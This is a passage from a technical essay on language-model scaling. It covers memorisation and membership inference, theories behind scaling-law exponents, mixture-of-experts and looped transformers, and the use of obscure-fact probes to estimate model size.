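where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size, because larger models overfit repeated text faster. Even so, their full formula often recommends a larger model and fewer epochs. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed budget, it recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, while Muennighoff's formula recommended 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. When the team trained both models, the larger had the lower loss, at 2.88 nats against 2.96. Strong weight decay, the setting that Kim and colleagues had also found important, cut the penalty constant by about 70 per cent.

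The best number of epochs also depends on the kind of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long worked-out reasoning can work better with several passes through a small dataset than with the same computation used on more examples.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

A model might retain some trace of a text that it can't recite. Membership inference is a way to detect such traces. Morris and colleagues used its simplest form, a loss test, to tell training sequences from unseen ones, and found this much easier than extraction. For some models, the test scored 0.97 out of 1 even though the models couldn't complete a single training sequence.

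They fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the score to the amount of training data relative to the model's capacity. The printed formula has this ratio upside down, since it would make detection perfect for an infinite dataset. With the ratio corrected and rewritten in tokens per parameter, t, the law is approximately

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{1.34}{1 + e^{\,0.52t - 1.13}}\right]$$

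Morris and colleagues then tested the law on two larger models, training each on three amounts of deduplicated web text:

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The predictions are accurate at both ends of the curve and less accurate in the steep middle. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio, the predicted score is 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Most recent models train on far more text per parameter. The law applies only to this simple test on single sequences of 64 tokens, so a better test or a longer text might still allow a score above chance.

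### Why most text leaves so little trace

A model can recite a whole novel even though a test can't tell whether it has seen a typical paragraph. The main reason is that the novel's text, or parts of it, probably appeared in the training data many times, while Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data. On their largest deduplicated datasets, models completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones, so any successes came from text that was easy to guess.

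Other experiments link memorisation to repetition. Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the same web collection with and without its duplicates. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, removing duplicates cut the extraction rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. Removing duplicates didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the process missed some near-duplicates. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations.

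Distinctive wording may also make text easier to memorise, though the evidence is weaker. Tirumala and colleagues found that models learn names and numbers before verbs and adjectives, and that a model memorised training examples faster when they put a unique number in front of each one. But the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that simpler, more predictable text is easier to memorise, and the sequences memorised in Borkar and colleagues' experiments were also more predictable than average. Both could be true if a distinctive opening helps a model identify a passage and a predictable continuation leaves it less to store.

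Lack of capacity doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 70B can repeat one novel word for word and almost nothing of another. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 270,000 bits of information at 1 bit per character. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 140 billion bits, enough for about 500,000 books of that length. Every book in Books3 would fit, even if the average one were twice as long as *Gatsby*, though other training text also takes up capacity.

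## Which parts of the data a model of a given size learns

If a model has unused capacity, something besides capacity must determine which parts of its training data it learns, and the obvious candidate is frequency. If models learn common things before rare ones, a larger model learns more of the rare ones. A short calculation shows that this order of learning could also produce the power law in the loss.

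### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that predicting text takes a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. Continuing a numbered list might be one, and recalling a capital city another. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. Rank the skills from most to least common, and suppose that the share of tokens that depend on the k-th skill is

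$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+a)}}{\zeta(1+a)}$$

Here a is a positive constant, and ζ(1+a) is the sum of $k^{-(1+a)}$ over every k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that lacking a skill costs c extra bits on each token that depends on it. If a model has learned the n most common skills, its reducible loss is

$$L_n - E = c\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\zeta(1+a)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(1+a)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{c}{a\,\zeta(1+a)}\,n^{-a}$$

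The loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills, with exponent a.

If a = 0.5, about 38 per cent of tokens depend on the most common skill, one in 2,600 on the hundredth most common and one in 21,000 on the four-hundredth. A model that has learned the 100 most common skills lacks the one it needs on 7.6 per cent of tokens, and a model that has learned the top 400 lacks it on 3.8 per cent. If a missing skill adds 2 bits to the loss on each token that needs it, quadrupling the number of skills by adding 300 rare ones halves the reducible loss, from 0.15 to 0.08 bits per token.

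Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so n is proportional to N and the size exponent is also a. They also assumed that a model learns a skill only after seeing it used some fixed number of times, τ. A text of D tokens contains about $Dp_k$ uses of skill k, so the last skill a model can learn from it is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. This makes n proportional to $D^{1/(1+a)}$ and the data exponent a/(1+a). In the example, going from 100 skills to 400 takes four times the parameters but eight times the text, because the four-hundredth skill is used one-eighth as often as the hundredth.

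### How well the skill model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. For each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, while small networks learned each puzzle quite abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent. The predicted exponents were less accurate. The exponent for loss against training steps was predicted to be 0.29 but measured 0.45, because rare puzzles took less extra training than their rarity implied.

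Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a network on two such puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other, and the rare one took only about twice as long to learn. Popular training methods adjust the parameters by similar amounts whether the signal from the data is strong or weak. The common puzzle dominates those adjustments until the network has solved it, and then they go almost entirely towards learning the rare one. In the extreme case, the network learns skills one after another, and the size and data exponents are equal.

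The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues left out the largest of seven Pythia models because it did not fit the trend. In the other six, the loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, so the skill frequencies should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083. To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose losses would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many groups made sense, including one for number sequences that go up by one. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. On their own puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

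The expected slope is also uncertain. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the same Pythia losses with an irreducible loss included, and the exponent nearly doubled. That would put the expected slope at about −1.15, closer to the measured one, but the grouping method is too rough to give this closer match much weight.

Chinchilla's exponents don't settle the matter either. In the skill model, the data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent. DeepMind's original size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. But Epoch AI's refit gave 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, and *Physics of Skill Learning* points out that nearly equal exponents fit the domino picture better. Both pictures have a problem if skill frequencies follow the same law as word frequencies, which fall roughly as 1/k. In that case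 a = 0, and the loss would not fall as a power law in size.

Michaud and colleagues considered the all-or-nothing assumption their riskiest. On most tokens, the loss improves gradually over several model sizes. These tokens may depend on many skills at once, but the researchers conceded that treating learning as smooth might be simpler. They also noted that they treat extra parameters only as extra capacity, although larger models also learn more from each token.

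### Exponents from the statistics of text

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reached similar exponents from linguistics. Imagine a text in which every token names a numbered fact and gives its value, a random bit that is perfectly predictable only after its first appearance. Suppose the frequency of the k-th fact falls as $k^{-1/v}$, with v between 0 and 1, a power law like Zipf's law for word frequencies. The number of different facts in the first t tokens then grows as $t^v$, which is Heaps' law. The chance that the next token brings a new fact falls as $t^{-(1-v)}$, and so does the reducible loss. With v = 0.8, ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many facts, and the chance that the next token brings a new one drops by 37 per cent.

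This is the skill model with 1/v in place of 1 + a. Dębowski also proved a lower limit on the loss for a much wider class of texts, which means the data exponent can be at most 1 − v and the size exponent at most (1 − v)/v. Size in this theorem means the information in the model, in bits, so the size limit here is a storage limit.

Measurements with a compression program give a v of about 0.8 in texts of up to a billion tokens, which would cap the exponents at 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size. The Chinchilla exponents exceed both caps. Perhaps v is smaller in larger collections of web text, or the theorem's assumptions don't hold there. The theorem also concerns the worst-predicted stretch of later text, while scaling laws describe the average loss.

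Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent without reference to skills. They used two properties of a text. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. With n tokens of context, a perfect predictor's loss exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They took this correlation to fall as $n^{-\delta}$.

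In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the longest useful context n* satisfies

$$(n^*)^{-\delta} = D^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n^* = D^{1/(2\delta)}$$

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, and therefore to $D^{-\gamma/(2\delta)}$. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, γ was 0.325 and δ was 0.88, so the predicted value of $\gamma/(2\delta)$ is 0.185. Ten times as much text should make the useful context 3.7 times longer and cut the reducible loss by about 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted value is 0.141.

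Both predictions agreed, within the margins of error, with models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. The formula has no constants to adjust, though they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models because nobody can count every possible context. In these experiments, the useful context was only a few tens of tokens long. The theory doesn't give an exponent for model size, because it assumes that the model is large enough.

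### Power laws when the data have none

The skill model and both of these derivations assume a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on data without one. They built a random network of 8,192 points, each with about 13 neighbours, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a random neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the connections between them follow a power law. The transformers' loss in predicting the next point still fell as a power law, which fitted much better than an exponential curve. The exponent was about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data.

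They then trained the same kind of model on text progressively closer to real language, first text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, then text written by tiny transformers, and finally web text. The size exponent fell from 0.98 for token pairs to about 0.5 for web text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. A scaling law therefore does not require a power law in the data, although the type of data still affected the size exponent.

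Such power laws may come from geometry. A model represents each feature of its text, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model is wide. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this in a small artificial model by controlling how much overlap it allowed.

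With little overlap, the model represented only the most common features and ignored the others. Its loss was then roughly the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the skill model. With strong overlap, it represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. In a space of m dimensions, many more than m directions can be nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m. The 1/m scaling held for many frequency distributions, as long as they were not too skewed.

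The theory predicts that loss falls with width at an exponent of 1. Four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, came close to this, with an exponent of 0.91. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as about the 2.5th power of width, so an exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to 0.88 for width. The theory doesn't cover the amount of data or the effect of depth, so it can't predict the exponent for total parameters by itself.

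Token frequencies can still matter when width is the limiting factor. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random embeddings of limited width. The paper derives the model's excess loss from the width, the vocabulary size and the exponent in Zipf's law, and the predicted curves closely match results on two collections of real text.

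Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the geometric account to a full scaling law. They combined the 1/width term from superposition with the 1/depth term from the earlier work on similar layers. The parameter count N grows as width² × depth. In the best shape, width and depth stay in proportion, so each grows as $N^{1/3}$ and both terms fall as $N^{-1/3}$.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) attributes a data exponent of one third to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one option, training has to push the scores far apart, and the training signal weakens as they separate. The paper reports that a single softmax layer with sharply peaked outputs is enough to give this exponent in artificial models. In real language models, it finds the expected growth of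 scores in some attention layers but not in the final layer that predicts tokens.

| Account | Source of the power law | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Frequencies of skills | a | a/(1 + a) |
| Dębowski | Frequencies of facts | at most (1 − v)/v | at most 1 − v |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Correlations and predictability at a distance | not covered | 0.14 and 0.19 |
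| Enoch and Dohmatob | Frequencies of tokens | for width only, depends on Zipf's law | not covered |
| Liu, Liu and Gore | Overlap between features | 1 for width | not covered |
| Liu and Gore | Overlap, similar layers and softmax | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Liu and Gore argue that the data change only the constants in front of the power laws, and that the exponents are fixed. When they let the exponent for training time vary, four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. They suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues' lower exponents describe early training, before the predictions become sharply peaked. The random network doesn't refute their argument either, because predicting a walker with 13 equally likely next steps never requires a peaked prediction.

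I don't put much weight on the match with Chinchilla's size exponent, though, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that it depends heavily on how researchers count parameters.

These theories disagree about what a small model does with rare skills or features. In the skill model, it doesn't learn rare skills at all. Under strong superposition, it represents every feature, but with some interference because their directions overlap. Common features had the least overlap, so rare ones had more interference. Both theories therefore imply that a small model should do worst on what is rare in its training data.

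### Why small models miss rare tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied a simple model that learns a mixture of linear prediction tasks, each with its own features. The model's width limits how many features it can represent. They proved that the best model of a given width keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and importance, where a feature's importance is how much it reduces the loss on its own task.

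Suppose that 95 per cent of examples come from one task and 5 per cent from another, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying each feature's importance by its task's frequency gives 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common task, and 0.05 and 0.01 for the first two features of the rare task. A model with room for four features learns only features of the common task, however much data it gets. A model with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature, because 0.05 is greater than the 0.04 for the common task's fifth. The smaller model could have learned the rare task if trained on it alone, but learning more of the common task reduces its loss more. A task can also go unlearned because it is complex, since its importance is then spread over many features.

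The theorem describes the best possible model, which training might not find. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at what happens between one example of a rare task and the next. The first example shifts the parameters slightly towards the rare task, and then many examples of common tasks shift them again. If the model still has a lot to learn about the common tasks, those later updates are strong and erase the earlier shift. In a wider model that has already learned the common tasks well, the updates are weak, and the effect of the rare example lasts until the next one.

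They tested this by withholding the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which changed the timing but kept the task's overall frequency the same. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow models learned some of the task from each batch and lost almost all of it before the next, while wide models kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced what models of every width had learned by the end, but the reduction was far larger in narrow models. The gaps would have made no difference if models simply filled their storage in order of frequency.

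The team repeated the test with OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition, which used 100 arbitrary tokens as symbols. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, half for training and half for testing. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of 50,000 steps would contain about 5,000 examples, or one for each training question.

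Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed. They also answered more of the test questions correctly, so they had learned the rule and not just the training answers. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough showed grokking. At the same overall frequency, loss on the comparison task was higher when the examples arrived in clumps up to 100 batches apart than when they were evenly spread.

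Huang and colleagues then measured how closely the direction in which ordinary text pushed the relevant neurons matched the direction that the comparison task needed. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction, the overlap averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, varying widely between batches, and less than 0.0001 in the model with a billion. Geometry probably explains part of this difference, since random directions are closer to perpendicular in a wider model. That part would be the same interference that Liu, Liu and Gore found between features, but acting during training.

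These experiments cover two small artificial tasks, and none of the models was trained on the very large amount of text per parameter that companies now use. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations for why larger models learn more.

### The Chinchilla exponents in Huang and colleagues' argument

Huang and colleagues motivate their experiments with an argument from the additive scaling law that contains a slip. They give the exponent with which reducible loss falls with model size as 0.46 for unlimited data and 0.34 for compute-optimal training, and conclude from the difference that a larger model can reach losses that a smaller one never will.

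DeepMind published Chinchilla's size exponent for loss as 0.34, not 0.46, and the data exponent should be 0.28 (or 0.37 in the refit), not the 0.51 they quote. Their figures look more like DeepMind's exponents for how the best model size and amount of text grow with compute. The difference disappears with the correct values, because in the additive formula the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model is a constant multiple of $A/N^{\alpha}$, so it falls with model size at the same rate as it would with unlimited data.

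Their conclusion still holds, because the catch-up limit applies for any positive exponents, whether or not the two are equal. But that limit describes only average loss. Only the experiments show that the tasks a small model fails to learn are the rare and complex ones.

### Rare facts and low-value text

Forgetting between occurrences would help explain why larger models' advantage in *From Data to Knowledge* was mainly on rare facts. It would also help explain why the larger models in Tirumala and colleagues' experiments retained more of a batch seen only once. It could also contribute to larger models' greater sample efficiency, since a model that retains more of each rare example until the next one appears will learn more from the same number of tokens.

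Training on more text also helps a model learn rare facts, because it sees each one more times. A fact that appears once in every billion tokens would have come up about 300 times in Gopher's training and 1,400 times in Chinchilla's. In the much smaller models trained on invented biographies, a similar increase in exposures let a model store more.

The rest of the training text can matter even more. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful biographies with seven parts of junk, meaning text with nothing worth remembering. The model saw each useful fact 100 times, as it would have without the junk, but stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge. A model with 100 million parameters, which would store about 1 bit per parameter without the junk, would store roughly 5 million bits instead of 100 million, or the biographies of about 90,000 people instead of 1.8 million.

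Allen-Zhu and Li recovered most of this capacity by labelling the useful text with its source, for example by putting a website's name at the start of each document. With the same facts and the same amount of junk, useful storage then fell only by about half, so the same model would store facts about around 900,000 people. Presumably the label lets the model learn which sources are worth remembering. It may also reduce interference, since seven-eighths of the updates come from junk and could overwrite what the model has just learned about a person, much as common tasks overwrite rare ones.

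The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but the mix of training data determines what fills that capacity and whether it gets filled. Someone who wants a model to learn something in particular can therefore change the data instead of making the model larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be the more efficient way to teach it, and Allen-Zhu and Li's labels increased useful storage tenfold without adding any facts or a meaningful number of parameters.

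## Whether stored facts and reasoning scale differently

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every layer, so adding parameters also adds computation. A larger model might therefore do better because it stores more or because it calculates more. Some newer designs separate the two, either by adding parameters that most tokens skip or by sending each token through the same parameters several times. If extra parameters mainly add storage, adding rarely used ones should improve recall of facts more than reasoning, and reusing parameters should improve reasoning more than recall.

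### Parameters that most tokens skip

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in each layer with several MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. With 64 experts and two used per token, the model stores 64 sets of MLP parameters but does the computation of only two. The parameters a token uses are called active.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models on invented biographies. With 32 experts, a model used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token, but its capacity to store facts was lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total by a factor of just 1.3. If the ordinary model holds 2 bits per parameter, the mixture-of-experts model holds about 1.5 bits per parameter overall, or 17 bits per active parameter. A 16-bit parameter can't hold 17 bits, so some of the knowledge must be in experts that any one token skips.

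In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested recall and reasoning separately. For recall, they made phone books pairing five-letter names with eight-digit numbers, and looked for the largest book each model could learn with over 90 per cent accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models did as well as ordinary ("dense") models with the same total number of parameters. One with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. For reasoning, models had to find the shortest path between two points in unfamiliar networks of 50 points. Extra experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

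A calculation from the same paper shows why recall needs so few active parameters. Suppose a one-layer model has to learn n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, and its router divides the examples evenly among K experts. Each expert then needs about n/K parameters, and the router needs about Km, where m is the model's width. Each token uses the router and one expert, so, leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{active parameters} \approx \frac{n}{K} + Km$$

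The number of active parameters is smallest when the number of experts, K, is √(n/m), where n is the number of labels and m is the width. With a million labels and a width of 100, the best choice is 100 experts, which gives about 20,000 active parameters per token, while a dense model would use about a million. The model with experts still has just over a million parameters in total, because it has to store all the labels.

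Experts can't replace width in the same way. If the total number of parameters stays fixed, a model with K experts has to be narrower than a dense one by a factor of √K. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model below a certain width can't always tell whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph, however many experts it has.

Models trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text showed a similar pattern. Scores on five sets of factual questions depended on total parameters. On tests of common sense and mathematics, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. At equal loss, however, the two designs did about equally well on these tests, and the mixture-of-experts models reached that loss with fewer active parameters. So for a given amount of computation per token, extra experts improved reasoning, though less than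 they improved recall.

Some designs from 2026 add a table that only stores numbers. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) explains that a fixed formula converts short runs of input tokens into row numbers, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its running calculation. The model reads a fixed number of rows per token, however long the table is. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) calls this approach "a new axis of sparsity". In a related design, the memory layer, the model chooses rows by comparing its internal state with a list of learned keys.

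A lookup table is closer to pure storage than an expert is, but if adding one improved a model's reasoning, the storage view could still hold. Looking up a familiar phrase saves the model's early layers from having to piece it together, which may free them for other work.

### Using the same layers repeatedly

Transformers that reuse their parameters are now called looped models. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, they did slightly better than standard transformers at equal N. A model that loops four layers six times does roughly as much computation as a 24-layer model but has only as many parameters as a 4-layer one.

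Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a one-layer model got almost none right. Looping the layer 12 times raised its accuracy to 99.6 per cent, and a model with 12 separate layers scored 100 per cent. On artificial problems modelled on school arithmetic, one layer scored 24.5 per cent. The same layer looped eight times scored 73.2 per cent, as did a model with eight separate layers.

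They also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. These are average scores in per cent, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the 4-layer and 24-layer models looping closed:

| Task | 4 layers | 4 layers, looped 6 times | 24 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 52% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 61% |
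| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 77% |
| Tracing the values of variables | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 133% |

As the storage view predicts, looping helped least with factual questions. But it still more than tripled the 4-layer model's score on them without adding parameters, so a lack of storage can't have been the only thing limiting the model.

Whether looping helps more with reasoning or with factual recall also depends on which layers are repeated. Saunshi and colleagues tested a version that repeated only the middle layers and had as many parameters as a 12-layer model. It closed 94 per cent of the gap between 12-layer and 24-layer models on factual questions, but only 62 per cent on maths problems. The maths gap was just 2.6 points, so the 62 per cent figure is unreliable.

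Measuring stored knowledge in bits gives a clearer answer than test scores do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment with models of 1 million to 40 million parameters and 1,000 exposures per fact. The models held about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

In the same study, looping greatly improved multi-step calculation. The models had to work out nested expressions with up to 24 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and give the answer immediately. On the longest expressions, a 3-layer model scored 11 per cent, and 92 per cent when looped four times. A model with 12 separate layers, which uses the same amount of computation as the looped model, scored 35 per cent. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain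 three facts together.

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that sharing parameters makes a repeated procedure easier to learn, because separate layers would each have to learn their own copy of it. They also prove that a simplified looped transformer can determine whether two points in a network are connected, using a number of loops that grows only as the logarithm of the distance between them. Each loop can join paths found in the previous loop, which doubles their length.

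The same team trained two larger looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters and uses its layers four times. It scored 82 on a set of competition maths problems, against 60 for Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but 67 against Qwen3's 73 on the MMLU exam questions. This fits the prediction, but Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens of different text, and Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics and worked solutions, so its maths advantage could come partly from the data.

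The Ouro model's MMLU score also rose from 41 after one loop to 67 after four. Zhu and colleagues found larger gains in subjects that need more reasoning. However, the model had learned to spread its computation over four loops, so its score after one loop probably understates what an ordinary model of the same size could do.

### The best model size for facts and for code

If facts take up more parameters than skills do, the best way to divide a training budget between parameters and text should depend on what the model is for. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters and nine compute budgets. For each budget, they found which model size gave the lowest loss on answers to factual questions and which gave the lowest loss on computer code. The best size for factual questions was larger than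 the usual compute-optimal size, while the best size for code was smaller, which left more of the budget for training text.

Roberts and colleagues tested whether facts needed more parameters than code because of the training mix, which was about 58 per cent fact-rich text and only 20 per cent code. They varied both shares at the smallest compute budget, for which the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 220 million parameters. Raising the share of code increased the best model size for code, and raising the share of fact-rich text did the same for facts, though less clearly. Facts still needed more parameters when the shares were equal. They suggest that this is because facts are harder to compress than code.

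This is consistent with Chinchilla recalling facts better than Gopher. Gopher was presumably larger than the best size for its training budget, even for facts. Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because writing it requires remembering many function names, and much of it is routine.

### Guessing a model's size from the facts it knows

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. If obscure facts need storage space that better model design cannot reduce, the number of these facts a model can reproduce should indicate roughly how large it is. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) introduced a test based on this idea in April 2026 and later revised it. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including questions about the year a little-known museum opened or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist.

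Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters. This agrees with the results for phone books and biographies.

The relation with size is partly built into the test. Li set the levels by checking which of six reference models could answer each question. Five are open models ranging from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters. Each step up to the next reference model should add about one level, or a seventh of the marks, which alone would produce a rise of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. This design also explains how the score can follow the logarithm of size even if storage is proportional to size. However, models from 19 companies fell near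 the same line, which the design didn't guarantee.

The estimates for closed models are much less reliable. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that the code raised negative scores to zero at each level, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not consider reliable either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the study in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

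Several things besides size affect the score:

- **Written-out reasoning** added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, but 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Li's scale, 17 points is equivalent to about 12 times as many parameters.
- **Refusals** can hide knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions at one of the harder levels, compared with 15 per cent for the older model.
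- **Training data** affect which facts a model has had a chance to learn. For 78 of the questions, the number of visits to the relevant Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that knew the answer.
- **Distillation**, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, can't increase the small model's capacity, but it might help fill it.
- **Search tools** would let a model answer without storing anything. Li considers this unlikely here, because no model answered more than about 28 per cent of the most obscure questions.

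Comparing models over time is more informative than any single estimate. Earlier work had found that the model size needed for a given level of ability halved about every 3.5 months. If obscure facts followed that trend, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by only 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalysed the original data on obscure facts in several ways and found the same lack of improvement each time.

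Small models have caught up with older, larger ones in reasoning but not in recalling obscure facts. Small models' limited storage would explain this, but so might commercial priorities. Companies have good reason to train small models on worked solutions, often written by larger models, but little reason to train them on obscure facts such as when a museum opened.

### What size provides besides storage

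The evidence supports a version of the storage view in which total parameters largely determine how many facts a well-trained model can hold, even if the model uses only a few of those parameters for each token. Reasoning depends more on the computation per token and on the model's width and depth. In a dense model all of these usually grow together, so N, the parameter count in a scaling law, reflects more than storage capacity.

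Saunshi and colleagues' language models give a rough idea of how much extra computation helps without new parameters. The 4-layer model had a loss of 2.31 nats per token, its looped version 2.17 and the 24-layer model 2.00, so looping provided about 45 per cent of the improvement from using 24 separate layers. Looping a 12-layer model twice provided about a third of the improvement from 12 layers to 24. The rest of the improvement needed new parameters, but it may not all come from storing more facts, because separate layers can also carry out different calculations.

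A large model can also have some of the advantages of a looped one. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that kept each block of four layers very similar to the next. The penalty barely changed the model's loss but raised its score on maths problems from 29.3 to 36.4 per cent. Its score on factual questions also rose slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 per cent, so the small differences remaining between the blocks were apparently enough to store the facts the model had learned.

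## Whether the training data fix the range of outputs

The two-part interpretation also holds that the distribution of the training data governs the range of a model's outputs. James Betker made a very strong version of this claim in a 2023 blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. Betker had spent almost a year at OpenAI training image and text generators, and noticed that quite different designs produced the same images when given the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour comes from "your dataset, nothing else", and that names such as ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

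The post gives no measurements, but a good argument supports its claim. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only when its probabilities equal the source's. Two models that reach that minimum must therefore give every text the same probability, whatever their design. If training pushes every model towards the minimum, the data determine the probabilities they all approach.

### How close models get to their source

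That argument describes a limit that real models don't reach. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.16 nats per token above the minimum, so on average it gives the correct next token about 86 per cent of the probability that a perfect predictor would. This shortfall is small for a single token, but it compounds over longer text, and the model makes a typical 500-token passage from the source about 10³⁴ times less probable than a perfect predictor would.

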